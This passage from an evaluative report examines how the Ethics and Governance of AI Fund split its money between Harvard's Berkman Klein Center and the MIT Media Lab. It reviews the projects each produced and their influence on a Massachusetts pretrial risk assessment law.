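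Being early can also make research more valuable. Gordon Pennycook of the University of Regina, whose team received $275,000 to study misinformation, told the evaluators that the team's work was influential because it was among the first on fake news. Pennycook said papers from the grant had gathered well over 2,000 citations. The FAT ML organisers planned to maintain a bibliography of their field, but within a year there was too much research to keep up with. A funder that arrived two years later would have had less chance to shape either subject.

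But this justifies the smaller grants better than the large ones. Most of the money went to two established centres in multi-year support, based on a written proposal, so the Fund was not betting quickly on an unknown group or running an experiment it could easily abandon. Speed also didn't require the Fund to rely on contacts after the first year. It could have run an open call with far more than $750,000 in 2018, alongside the urgent grants.

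Etulain and colleagues advise future funders to scan the field and survey organisations about priorities before choosing whom to fund, so that they find groups they don't already know. This would slow the process somewhat, though a short survey could be quicker than a competition.

They also suggest limits. The summary of the evaluation proposes "a quota/cap on the number of grants" for certain types of organisation, countries or interests, while the full recommendations propose a minimum level of diversity. Either version might not have changed the main imbalance. The anchors received 62% of the money through only five of the 41 awards, so a cap would have had to apply to dollars, rather than the number of grants, to affect them.

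The evaluators also recommend agreeing at the start on how the grants should produce change, choosing a few measures, and reviewing the results every three or six months. The Initiative did not do this, and grantees reported results in too many different ways for a fair comparison, so nobody can say whether a dollar achieved more as an annual, network or challenge grant.

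## How MIT and Harvard divided the work

Berkman Klein and the Media Lab described two problems in their joint proposal of April 2017, which Etulain and colleagues quote. The people who knew how to design AI systems had too little contact with those who understood the social, ethical and legal consequences, and a small group of experts knew far more about the technology than the many people it would affect. In response, the two institutions proposed to build a community, run short research and pilot projects, and provide education, training and outreach.

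Under Berkman Klein's first-year grant agreement, from September 2017, the collaboration would also "create a common roof" of workshops, forums and other meetings for people from universities, civil society and industry. The evaluators later judged the Initiative partly by this goal, although they had only a vague idea of what a successful common roof would look like.

The proposal and the grant agreements do not appear to be public, and none of the launch statements assigns separate tasks to MIT and Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center wrote in January 2017 that the two would "work together" to build networks across disciplines, and Harvard Law School published nearly the same text. The MIT News article *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* also described a single network of faculty, fellows and staff, but it mentioned existing research at the lab by Iyad Rahwan's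 group on the moral choices of self-driving cars and by Cynthia Breazeal's group on the ethics of human-robot interaction.

Berkman Klein's later page about the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative lists three research areas for the center: how governments use and regulate automated systems, how those systems affect social media and civic life, and what universities could do to preserve human autonomy. The page does not describe the Media Lab's share of the work.

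The division of labour therefore shows only in what each institution did. Broadly, the Media Lab built software and ran experiments, while Berkman Klein compared rules, advised governments and taught. Of the 21 products in the Caribou evaluation, the lab made four, all software tools or platforms, and Berkman Klein made two, a database and a dashboard for finding connections between AI topics. But both institutions worked on self-driving cars, criminal justice and social media.

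### What each institution received

| | Berkman Klein | Media Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual awards | 3 (2017, 2018, 2019) | 2 (2017, 2018) |
| Total | $8,314,773 | $6,167,663 |
| Share of the anchors' money | 57% | 43% |
| Average award | about $2.8 million | about $3.1 million |

Berkman Klein received more in total because the Fund paid it for a third year. The Media Lab's average award was larger, but the evaluators give only totals, so the two institutions may have received equal amounts in the first two years. If they did, Berkman Klein's third award was about $2.1 million.

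Neither Etulain and colleagues nor Berkman Klein's page about the Initiative explains why the lab received no third award, so the explanations here are guesses. Ito's resignation in September 2019 is an obvious possible reason, but no document links the two, and the month in which the Fund decided on its 2019 award to Berkman Klein is not public. The lab may also have needed more time to use its second award, since its final report on that year dates from February 2020, five months after Berkman Klein's. Cost could have mattered too, because a third award of average size would have exceeded the $2.7 million that the Fund never awarded.

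### Berkman Klein's projects

Berkman Klein's research included the Principled AI project, which compared the principles that various organisations had published for developing AI. The center also built a database of public information about the risk assessment tools that American courts use. Etulain and colleagues list both but do not record who used them. In 2018, the center wrote short guides for regulators about self-driving cars.

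The evidence of an audience is better for the AGTech Forum, which Berkman Klein launched in 2017 to teach state attorneys general, the chief lawyers of American states, and their staff about privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The center reported that people from 36 attorney general offices had attended across four meetings, but the evaluators describe no case or policy that resulted.

In November 2017 Berkman Klein and ITS Rio held the three-day Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion in Rio de Janeiro on behalf of the Network of Centers, an international group of academic institutions that study the internet. More than 170 people from over 40 countries attended.

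The center's media research led to *Network Propaganda* (2018), a book by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts that grew out of a collaboration with MIT's Center for Civic Media. The researchers mapped how online media outlets behaved at important political moments. Berkman Klein reported in 2019 that researchers in France, Germany, Spain and Colombia were using the same method to study their own elections.

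Besides its work for the OECD's expert group, the center advised Germany's Digital Council. In its progress reports, the center said that it had influenced Germany's AI strategy and that a study by its Youth and Media team had informed UNICEF's guidance on AI and children.

Jack Balkin of Yale and Zittrain set out the idea of "information fiduciaries", under which internet companies would owe their users a duty of loyalty, somewhat as a doctor or lawyer does, in The Atlantic in October 2016. Berkman Klein developed the idea, and the evaluators credit this work with supporting the Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz proposed in 2018. The evaluators also list the Atlantic article as work produced under the Initiative, although it appeared three months before the Fund's launch. The Fund may have helped to develop and promote the idea, but it did not pay for the initial work.

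Facebook adopted the center's free lessons on AI and translated them into more than 30 languages. Harvard's metaLAB, an arts and design group, spent some of the money on ten projects on AI and art, which it showed in more than 45 exhibitions in 11 countries.

### The Media Lab's projects

Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars, was the lab's best-known project. Rahwan's team published its main results in *Nature* in 2018. The lab counted 115 pieces of media coverage and reported that a member of a German commission had called the research important to drafting ethical guidelines for autonomous vehicles.

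The project also influenced Berkman Klein. Zittrain told the evaluators that it suggested one way to work out what information fiduciaries should owe their users, which was to ask people how they expected companies to treat them.

The lab's other projects were more technical, and the evaluators found much less sign of anyone using them.

| Project | What the lab produced | Use reported in the evaluation |
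|---|---|---|
| Gobo | A tool that gives people control over the algorithms on their social media | The team took a 2019 Facebook post about why users see certain items as a sign that the company was paying attention |
| Turing Box | A marketplace where developers can upload algorithms for scientists to study | None |
| BayesDB | Open-source software that helps programmers answer questions about data in seconds | None |
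| Earshot | A search tool for American talk radio | None |
| Cardiolinguistics | A machine learning study that found no difference between the chest pain symptoms of men and women with angina | The lab sent the results to the American Heart Association and asked for new guidelines |

The evidence for Gobo's influence is weak, because Facebook had many other reasons to explain its feed. The angina study had a clear medical purpose but little to do with the ethics or governance of AI. The evaluators classified it as a demonstration of AI for the public good.

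The lab's reports also included results from CivilServant, the project on online behaviour that had its own grant. Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey publicly praised CivilServant's work in 2018. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections, added features based on CivilServant's research and sent advice on preventing harassment to hundreds of thousands of websites. These results are stronger than those of the lab's software, but they cannot be credited in full to both the lab's award and CivilServant's grant.

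In criminal justice, a Media Lab team called VerifAI studied the use of AI in the courts. It brought in people from several fields and reported that "truly multidisciplinary work is hard", because everyone had to learn the others' vocabulary. Much of the lab's criminal justice work involved colleagues at Harvard.

### Assembly and the joint course

MIT and Harvard were already running Assembly together when the Fund began. MIT News described it in 2017 as a programme on cybersecurity for experienced developers and other technology professionals. Participants took a three-week course at Harvard, then spent 12 weeks building projects in teams. With the Initiative's money, Assembly turned to AI and also brought in academics and staff from regulators.

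Its teams produced ten tools, frameworks and other responses to ethical problems in AI. The Data Nutrition Project, which develops labels for datasets, became a separate organisation. Working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, it found that none of the major dermatology datasets it assessed was representative of different skin colours.

Assembly also changed some careers. One member of the 2019 group became a full-time ethicist at their company, and Ania Calderon, a fellow in 2019–20, became managing director of Data & Society. She credited the mix of disciplines with starting "an exciting new path" in her career.

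Berkman Klein and the Media Lab also taught a joint course, Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI, in 2018 and 2019. Berkman Klein offered two seminars of its own on related subjects. Etulain and colleagues give no enrolment figures for these classes. In 2022 they found no sign that any of the three was still running.

Smaller joint efforts included a project with the Gobo team on digital literacy for young people. In 2018, people from both institutions had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to discuss AI and content moderation before he testified to Congress.

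### The Massachusetts letter

The two institutions also worked together to influence a Massachusetts law on pretrial risk assessment tools, which use data about past defendants to estimate how likely a new defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. On 27 October 2017 the state Senate passed a bill that would have required officials to create or choose such a tool to help judges decide whom to release. The bill called for tests to find and remove bias, and an amendment would have made information about the tool public.

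Eleven researchers replied two weeks later in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017), calling the bill's approach "cursory". Four of them, including Ito, worked at the Media Lab, and a fifth was the MIT computer scientist Ronald Rivest. The other six, including Gasser and Zittrain, were from Harvard. Ito, Gasser and Zittrain were the three signatories among the Fund's eight principals. All 11 wrote as individuals but noted that most of them belonged to the two institutions' joint research project on AI.

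The signatories did not reject the tools. They accepted that some might improve on existing practice, and asked the state to study the subject before requiring a tool, or at least before building or buying one. They wanted more work in five areas:

- **Bias:** The state should define fairness and decide how to handle facts, such as housing status, that can stand in for race or class. The researchers warned that no tool could escape trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.
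- **Testing:** Each jurisdiction should compare predictions with what defendants actually did, and independent experts should oversee the checks.
- **Use in court:** Judges and others needed training, because the line between "high" and "medium" risk is "a matter of policy, not math".
- **Kinds of risk:** A tool should separate the risk of missing court because of mental illness from the risk of committing a violent crime.
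- **Purchasing:** The state should consider building its own tool. After the disputed 2000 election, many local governments had bought unreliable voting machines and could not easily get out of the contracts.

Members of the group wrote to legislators again in February 2018, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). By then a committee was reconciling the House and Senate bills, both of which had provisions on risk assessment. In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues took a firmer position, arguing against any mandate to adopt the tools, partly because institutions might find it hard to give them up later.

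The Massachusetts legislature did roughly what they asked. In April 2018 it passed a law that set up a commission to review the bail system, including the possible use of risk assessment. The commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) advised against using the tools "at this time". Its members saw little need for them because only 12.6% of defendants failed to appear in court in the 2018 financial year. They also objected that many tools relied on arrest data that could be biased, and that many vendors kept their methods secret.

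It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the researchers. Etulain and colleagues write that legislators changed the bill in line with the recommendations, but their sources are the two institutions' progress reports and an interview with Ito. Will Brownsberger, a state senator who worked on the bill, gave a different emphasis in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package* (2017), a post he rewrote after the law passed. He explained that the Senate dropped its wider plan for bail after steady criticism from people it had expected to support it. Senators came to fear that the plan would lead judges to impose more conditions on people awaiting trial.

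Brownsberger does not mention the letters or explain what happened to the risk assessment mandate. The researchers may have been among the critics, but the Massachusetts Bail Fund, which posts bail for people who cannot afford it, also opposed the tool. The letters match the outcome closely enough that some influence is plausible, but that does not show that the legislature would have kept the mandate without them.

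The researchers later had another connection to the commission through Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard Law School who was one of the two experts to brief it on risk assessment. In July 2019, while the commission was at work, 27 researchers from six universities signed a statement against using risk assessment tools to reduce jail populations. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019) lists Zittrain as a signatory. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle presented the statement on the Media Lab's website.

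The statement was much more critical than the first letter. In 2017 the researchers had asked for better rules and more study, but the 2019 signatories argued that technical flaws undermined the tools' accuracy and effectiveness. Barabas, Ito, Zittrain and two Media Lab colleagues had presented the paper *Interventions over Predictions* at a 2018 conference. They wanted the debate to move from predicting what defendants would do to finding ways to help them or change the outcome.

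### How far the collaboration went

Etulain and colleagues concluded that the Initiative's "structure and incentives" did not produce sustained collaboration between Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, or among the grantees. The two institutions did some work together, and grantees sometimes attended each other's meetings, but nobody made an official effort to bring the funded projects together. That is a serious failing in a programme that promised to bring work under one roof, especially as the evaluators' suggested remedies, such as a newsletter or an annual meeting, would have cost little.

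The evaluators do not specify which incentives they meant. One may have been the Fund's practice of giving each anchor its own awards. Each also filed its own reports, so neither had to keep working with the other to account for its money. Most of the joint work with known dates also took place between 2017 and 2019, and the lab's last award was for 2018.

The evaluators' interviewees disagreed about the initiative's wider effect. Some said that a community working on AI ethics "definitely exists" and that the two institutions "definitely contributed to it". Others saw a healthy field in which computer science and social science had still not come together. The evaluators do not name these speakers, so readers cannot tell whether any of the praise came from the two institutions themselves.

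They also cite a ranking that put Harvard first and MIT third in the world for AI research. The ranking is weak support for the two centers' leadership because it covers whole universities and uses articles from 2015 to 2019, including two years before the Fund existed.

The organisations that survived are better evidence that the anchors helped build something. The Data Nutrition Project still had a part-time team in 2022, and Digital Asia Hub, which Berkman Klein had incubated, remained active in Hong Kong. Berkman Klein said it also helped create the hub's Thai branch and a center for AI and data governance at Singapore Management University. Assembly became part of the new Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which was recruiting fellows in 2022.
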